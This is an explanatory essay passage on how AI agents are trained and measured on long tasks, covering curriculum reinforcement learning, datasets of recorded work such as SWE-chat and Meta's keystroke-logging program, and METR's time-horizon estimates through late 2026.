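The third attempt is a process record. It contains a mistake, the evidence that it was a mistake, and the repair, whereas the project's published code would contain only the corrected rule. The mistake is also one this model makes. As in DAgger, the method from the racing game, the learner trains on situations it got itself into, but here no expert supplies the right action. Training can make the repair more common only if the model already finds it by itself at least occasionally.

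The formula gives every step in an attempt the same weight, so the wrong edit in the third attempt becomes more likely too. Repetition usually corrects this, because attempts that start with the wrong edit fail more often than attempts that don't. Over many rounds, training discourages the wrong edit but still encourages the model to undo an edit that didn't work.

### Why long tasks teach less

This correction by repetition works much better on short tasks. Suppose an agent takes five actions on a task that would take a person one minute and, at the same rate, 2,400 actions on a task that would take eight hours. Each attempt ends in a single pass or fail. If one attempt at the short task passes and another fails, they may differ in only one action, so the cause is fairly clear. Two attempts at the long task will differ in hundreds of actions, most of which had no effect on the result. The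 agent also gets 480 scores from 2,400 actions on short tasks, but only one from the same number of actions on the long task.

That one score will probably be zero. If the agent's chance of success halves with every hour of work, it will pass an eight-hour task about once in 256 attempts. The chance that all 16 attempts in a batch fail is 94%. When they do, every score equals the average, so the formula produces no change. If the agent passes a short task half the time, the chance of 16 identical scores is about one in 33,000.

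A model can learn the wrong lesson even from successful attempts. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that trained only on its own successful attempts. When it was allowed up to 20 steps, it began to associate going back a page or trying random links with success, because those actions happened to occur in attempts that worked. It needed several rounds of training to recover. The longer limit still helped on complicated sites where the agent had to explore, but made little difference on simple ones.

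Long tasks are often harder in ways other than length, so Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks with the same rules and type of reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. They attribute this to the model's trouble finding a successful sequence of actions and to a score that doesn't show which actions mattered.

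Two remedies helped in Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle). One let the agent use larger actions that bundled several steps, and the other divided the goal into smaller goals. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without more training. If that is generally true, developers need far fewer long practice tasks than the length of real projects would suggest.

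Skill at short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones, however. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate correct solutions to four-step tasks. The model learned to complete every four-step task, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. On the sixteen-step tasks, it chose the correct action only 50% of the time even when all the earlier steps it was shown were correct, so accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, which may account for some of the difference.

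The length of long projects is a separate reason that progress on them came late. Even if a model's pretraining text had been full of process records, a score after eight hours of work would still be hard to interpret, and this would slow the model's progress.

### Long practice made from short problems

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made longer practice tasks inexpensively by linking problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one example, a babysitter earns \$12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so she makes \$10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that, or \$100. A girl has half the money, her parents give her \$15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she needs \$5 more. The third problem uses this 5 as the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of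 two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year. The model is scored only on the final answer, 1,040.

Before this training, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 83% of single problems. If mistakes were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains. It actually solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall by adding a second factor to the constant-error model:

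$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the chance that everything is still correct after problem $j$, $p$ is the chance of solving a single problem, and $\sigma_j$ stands for the extra skills needed at that length, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For the second problem, $\sigma_2$ is about 0.51. This low value may partly reflect awkward numbers, since linking the problems changes their quantities, but it also fits the idea that state-tracking is a separate skill.

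The researchers then trained the model in five stages, starting with single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum (a planned order from easy to hard) with three other ways of using the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of chains each version solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this practice | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
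| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| All lengths mixed together | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Practice on single problems improved single-problem accuracy but barely improved accuracy on long chains. Practice on long chains alone mostly failed too. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of successes, and they prove in a simplified model that the shortage gets exponentially worse with length. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task once in 1,024 attempts, so it needs an enormous batch to learn anything. Under a curriculum, the model practices each step until it is about 93% reliable before moving on. When it starts on the tenth step, about 54% of its attempts reach that step without a mistake.

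In the proof, using a curriculum makes the batch size needed for a useful update grow linearly with length instead of exponentially. Scoring every step separately would reduce the batch size similarly, but someone would have to supply the scores. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that the network has a separate adjustable part for each length, which real models don't have.

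The curriculum also helped with some problems that weren't chains. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary practice on single problems. On propositional logic puzzles it rose from 23% to 47%, although it fell slightly in geometry. The curriculum was a better way to train the model, but it didn't solve long tasks, since the model still failed nine out of ten chains of five school problems. The chains also set the order of the problems in advance, so the model never has to choose which problem to solve next, or go back and change its approach to the first problem because of what it finds in the third.

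*KLong* (2026) applies a similar progression to much longer work. The researchers first collected thousands of long trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet on tasks based on research papers. The trajectories were too long to train on whole, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and kept the beginning of the task in each piece. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit in stages. The resulting agent did substantially better than other strong agents on very long tasks. Because the agent's first examples came from a more capable model, the result doesn't show that a model could reach this level through practice alone.

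Agents can also learn bad habits from long trajectories. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents trained on the longest trajectories were the most persistent at recovering from problems, but kept going when they should have stopped. On one simple task, an agent trained on trajectories half as long succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the one trained on the longest succeeded in three and took nearly twice as many turns. On another task, the agent trained on the longest trajectories often had a working script but broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

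### Does practice create habits or amplify them?

If reinforcement learning can create habits such as backtracking from nothing, the content of web text matters only at the start of training. If it can only make existing habits more frequent, a shortage of those habits in the text can limit what later training achieves.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of about the same size identical practice at Countdown, the number game. Both played poorly at first. Qwen-2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached about 60% accuracy, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%. Qwen's answers contained more backtracking and checking from the beginning, and both increased sharply as its accuracy improved. Llama's answers contained little of either at any stage. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters,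 also rarely backtracked, so size alone had not produced the habit.

The researchers then showed Llama some worked Countdown games containing backtracking before it started practicing, and it improved as much as Qwen. It improved just as much when all the worked games ended in wrong answers, which suggests that it was learning a way of working and not the solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left it at 30–35%, so the benefit did not come simply from writing more.

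Worked games are a rather specific kind of help, so the researchers also tried ordinary mathematical web pages. They selected text that showed more checking, backtracking and similar behavior, and continued Llama's pretraining on it. Llama then improved at Countdown about as fast as Qwen did. This strongly supports the weak version of the argument about published text. The web contained examples of the missing habits, but at their natural frequency they had not prepared Llama to benefit from practice.

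Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". Their evidence comes from small models and one game. It is also unclear why Qwen had the habits in the first place. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training data, which may have included reasoning written by other models.

Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128. With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning beat the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about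 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that the original model could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. By contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning added new ways of solving problems.

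Motwani and colleagues disputed this conclusion. They tested their curriculum-trained model on chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any it had practiced on, and allowed up to 128 attempts. It stayed well ahead of the original model, while a model that had practiced only on single problems did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reported higher success rates at 256 attempts, but it used a teacher model to help with problems near the limit of the student's ability, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can add something new. The result from Motwani and colleagues is better evidence of new ability because no stronger model had supplied solutions.

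The distinction matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a $10^{-23}$ chance of completing a 500-step task. If practice raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, that chance becomes 61%. Practice has only made familiar actions more frequent at each step, but the model now usually completes a task it had almost no chance of completing before. Yue and colleagues tested single answers rather than long interactions, and they suggested training over many rounds of interaction as one way to get past the limit they found.

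Training on text and training on practice are also becoming harder to separate. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a model that has finished its training to improve the next model's pretraining. The older model adds reasoning to the text and judges what the new model writes. The new model can therefore learn, from text, habits that the older model strengthened through practice, even if few people ever wrote such reasoning down.

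### Recording agents and people at work

Practice problems are only as realistic as their designers can make them. Records of real work don't have this limitation, and by 2026 many more of them were public, at least for programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The average session contains about 13 requests from the developer and 110 tool calls by the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with another tool. The AgentLogs collection is far larger.

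These sessions provide more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues also found that about 59% of the agents' code survived into the version the developer saved, while developers deleted 30% and the agents themselves rewrote 8%. A model could learn from this feedback which parts of a session went wrong. This is similar to DAgger, with the developer as the expert.

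But the records rarely cover long stretches of independent work. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted close to an hour or more. In a quarter of the sessions that produced saved code, the human wrote all of it, and the log shows what they asked the agent but not how they worked. The developers were also early adopters and may have kept embarrassing sessions private.

Researchers have turned some of these records into tests. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) built programming tasks from SWE-chat, and *SWE-Together* (2026) built others from several collections of donated sessions. AI companies have much larger private collections of conversations with their own products. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive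 personal information.

Companies also pay for new records. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day, or about \$130 each. Many are white-collar professionals teaching AI models to do their jobs. These payments show that AI companies consider the existing text inadequate, but they don't show that the companies are buying records of process, because an expert who writes a difficult question and a model answer has produced another finished product.

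Paying people to do tasks doesn't guarantee a record of how people work, either. OpenAI uses thousands of contractors, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. A model trained on such work learns from another model's process.

In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would log its American employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and take screenshots. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said this was impossible on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026).

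More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program. By early June, Meta was allowing staff to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month it suspended the program after some of the data became visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reported. Accounts conflict on whether any model was trained on the recordings.

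Companies were clearly collecting records of work on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, but how much these records improved their models is not well established. Even a perfect recording of an experienced accountant, like recordings of a good driver, would seldom show how to recover from the mistakes an AI agent makes. It also would not show what the accountant was thinking during a ten-minute pause before an email, when they may have made the most important decision of the day.

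### Work that neither source reaches

Practice requires a score that arrives soon enough to be useful. An agent can try to fix the leap-year bug eight times from the same starting point and learn the results within minutes. A company can open its first foreign office only once, may need five years to find out whether that was wise, and even then can't know what would have happened if it had waited. Choosing a research program or raising a child presents the same difficulty. A simulation can supply quick results, but the model then learns what works in the simulation, which may not work outside it.

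For other work, the result comes quickly, but people disagree about how good it is. Historians may read the same manuscript and differ on whether its argument holds up. Developers can use another model as a judge, as Tan and colleagues did to score the quality of text, but such judges have biases. Before training, theirs tended to favor a passage that felt complete over one that followed better from what came before. They corrected this by training it on pairs of passages in which another model had made one worse, so they knew which was better. Such pairs are much harder to make for two defensible interpretations of a historical event.

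A rubric, a list of things that good work should contain, can extend practice somewhat further. *KLong* used rubrics to grade long tasks based on research papers. Rubrics suit tasks whose goals somebody can list in advance, but they are less suited to original research because the best result may be one that nobody thought to list.

Recordings can cover some of this work, but much of it happens in conversations that no computer records. Even if a company stored every message and document that a manager produced in a year, it would still have to decide which of the manager's decisions a model should copy. If it waits for the results, the record will be years old, and the company will mistake good luck for good judgment. A model trained sooner will learn to act like a typical manager and repeat mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

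## Measured growth in the length of tasks AI can finish

Work that a computer can check quickly is the easiest for AI to practice and the easiest to measure. METR measures its time horizon almost entirely on such work. The time horizon is still the best record of how fast AI has moved from short tasks to long ones, and it goes back to 2019, so it can be used to test both versions of the argument about published text.

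### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task is to tell from the names of four files which one contains a list of commands. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it run 30 times faster.

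The measurement has three steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours altogether. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable human attempts and estimated the time themselves.
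2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times. A program scores the attempts, and the researchers turn each score into a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%. Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's formula with base 2, so each doubling of the human time subtracts $\beta$ inside $\sigma$. A different base would change $\beta$ but not the horizon.

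If an agent has a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 0.6$, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon, so its success rate on that task is $\sigma(-1.2)$, or about 23%. $\sigma(x)$ reaches 0.8 when $x$ is about 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, which is a task that takes a person about 24 minutes. The table compares this agent with one that has the same two-hour horizon but fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model.

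| Human time | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 came close to this example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first estimates of the task lengths GPT-5 can finish as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

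### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right odds for each task, that would have happened only about 60% of the time.

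The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that AI can do. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In a METR test using fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a two-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

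METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. This matters for the strong version because a ceiling should have appeared among the messier tasks first. Horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that extrapolating METR's curve greatly overstates what AI can do in real research.

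### From two seconds to a working week

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's hardly changes.

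METR revised the estimates in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives some of the revised estimates and the older estimate for GPT-2.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
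| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. A doubling time of 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days means about seventeenfold.

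Part of that difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimated times for the other 26.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it fails. Few were left, so the interval was wide. The set included 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, by METR's estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude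 Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

The growth surprised even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In mid-January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March Cotra expected more than 100 hours. The November figure that Faisal reported, about a working week, falls between the two forecasts.

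### The update of November 2026

METR needed harder tasks to continue the series. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on a new collection of tasks. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America.

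The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is tenfold growth a year. This falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it gives no clear sign that growth has slowed or sped up again. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 had not visibly begun by November.

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, nine months of growth at the new rate would give a horizon of about 68 hours, well above a 40-hour week. The two figures are easy to reconcile, because the February estimate's confidence interval includes values half as large. With that much uncertainty, the last few points can't reliably show whether the pace has changed.

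Longer tasks also make it harder to measure how long people take. To time five people on a two-week task, METR would have to pay for ten weeks of skilled work, and some of the people might fail. The more the collection relies on estimated times, the more the horizon depends on how well experts guess them.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

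The argument about published text explains one of these two results better than the other. Papers that introduce an evaluation describe the finished test and seldom the discarded versions, so a model has little material from which to learn how to design one. Grading an argument, however, is a short task, and the web is full of philosophical arguments with criticism attached. Failure there is better explained by the lack of an agreed answer to practice against than by missing records of long projects.

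### How far to trust the human times

Large errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people don't necessarily change the measured doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. Errors that vary with task length are more serious because they change the estimated growth rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results in late November under different assumptions. METR treats its figure for how long a human needs for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR also leaves out people who failed, who would presumably have needed longer. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference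 between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. If so, the human times for the longest tasks would be too short, and AI's progress would be faster than the curve suggests.

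Kwa and colleagues describe a possible bias in the other direction. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on their own tasks. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long the repairs would take engineers who already know the code, and they may be especially low for the easier repairs. That would make the older models' horizons too short and the growth since then look too steep.

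Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, then fitted the rising curve that best related difficulty to human time.

Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

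Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on tasks it hadn't been fitted to better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era AIs, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest AIs, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that tasks longer than those in the 2025 collection could bring another flat stretch or a steep one.

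This makes the early growth less impressive, since an AI could progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks without much new skill. Progress from half an hour to many hours required a real increase in ability. This later growth matters more to the argument about published text, because tasks of that length begin to involve repeated debugging and decisions that later work depends on.

### A ceiling that has not appeared

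A 40-hour week is 72,000 times as long as GPT-2's two seconds, or about 16 doublings. Growth sped up as the length of tasks AI could finish passed from minutes to hours. If the strong version were right, growth should have slowed as tasks came to depend on backtracking and state-tracking.

The recent models learned from far more than web text, but a defender who makes this point in effect accepts the weak version of the claim.

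Steady growth can't rule out a much higher ceiling because, as METR notes, the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Suppose the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling an AI has reached. If the ceiling were 80 hours, growth at 40 hours would have fallen to half its original rate, which would probably be visible. If it were 2,000 hours, about a year of work, growth would still be at 98% of its original rate, and no measurement of this kind could detect the difference.

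Cotra gives a reason to doubt that a ceiling at a month or a year would hold. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because whoever does it has to keep the whole problem in mind. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents can reliably finish 80-hour pieces, some could manage a project while others did the work, coordinating through written records. Cotra suspects this won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that their records don't capture, and dividing six months of work cleanly might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

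### Did practice cause the speed-up?

The weak version predicts that growth depends on what developers add to web text. Growth before 2023 does not fit this prediction well. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and GPT-4's, four years later, was between three and a half and five and a half minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months, even though developers gave models little of the practice described earlier. Bigger models and more text were apparently enough to lengthen it at a steady rate. However, these tasks were short, and a model can finish most of them without reversing an earlier decision.

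Growth then sped up at about the time developers began investing heavily in reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. Its successor, o3, was already further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain.

The kind of work that sped up is better evidence than the timing. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these fields, where answers are easy to check automatically. The paper found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models work without outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change. METR's judgment tasks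 fit the same pattern, although one round of results can't show how fast models are improving at them.

The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read support the same conclusion. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of o1's 32. Practice should correct this kind of habit. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because o1 failed on harder tasks.

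There is also evidence against practice being the main cause of this growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a forum post from August 2025, suggests that a large payoff from reinforcement learning might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that month. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, so progress was faster, but much more practice had not produced a very large jump.

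In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of models, a single $\beta$ for all AIs predicted unseen results better than a separate one for each. This suggests that AIs improved at short and long tasks together, which raises another doubt about whether practice mainly repaired a weakness at long tasks. If it had, newer AIs' success rates should fall more gently with task length than older ones' did, giving them a smaller $\beta$. This is only weak evidence, since a simpler formula often predicts better when data are noisy.

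More recently, AI may have sped up its own development. METR assessed this at Anthropic in a report of November 5. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. AI doing research can't explain the earlier speed-up, and practice may also have contributed to the later one, because AI research includes building practice tasks.

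The curve can't show whether practice caused the growth. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, and many things increased over those years, including model size, computing power, context window length and the quality of the tools around the models. Any of these would fit the curve about as well as practice does. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the formula as a convenient way to summarize success rates that doesn't explain how a model solves a problem or why it fails.

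Even if reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, it may not have done so by supplying the process that published text leaves out. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored automatically, much like the tasks that models practice on. Some of the gain could come from that resemblance, just as old exam questions contributed to GPT-4's exam scores. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give identical practice to two large models, only one of which had been trained on many process records, and compare their horizons. METR can measure only the models that companies choose to build, but Gandhi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with a small Llama model and a number game.

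## How agents do on real research work

Researchers at an AI company often give agents tasks that, unlike most of METR's, are neither self-contained nor easy to score automatically. They may depend on a private codebase built over years, or on an instruction that only a colleague would understand.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives figures for the company's own agents, drawn from the coding-agent sessions of everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures when it could determine the outcome, and OpenAI left out the rest. OpenAI grouped the remaining tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the results more reliable, but it also removes the work whose success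 is hardest to judge, so even these figures overrepresent tasks that are easy to check.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, but someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so the data hardly cover decisions about what to study.

In November OpenAI published new estimates, with an updated method, of how often agents succeeded without any human help. EconoTimes reported these figures:

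| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fall less with task length here than they would if agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work. In that case, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would become 21%, not 35%. The drop may be smaller because researchers delegate long tasks only when they think an agent has a good chance of success.

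The kind of work mattered more. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The reason may be that monitoring breaks up into short checks, while new serving code has to fit into a large system that is already running. Missing process records and a shortage of feedback don't explain the gap well, because few companies publish records of their training runs, while the web has plenty of serving code and programmers can test it.

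OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Because success rates vary by kind of work, such a change could raise the overall rate even if agents never improved. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers at first delegated only serving tasks and later made 39% of their requests about monitoring, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46%. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the actual rise.

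The table could also understate how much the agents improved. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, covers people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on individual accounts. The share who had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers became similarly ambitious, the tasks within each band probably got harder.

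OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, who criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They said the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

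### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam compares the company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. With the models matched, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A second comparison uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Naam's explanation is that people who build benchmarks choose tasks that a machine can mark, and these are tidier than most work.

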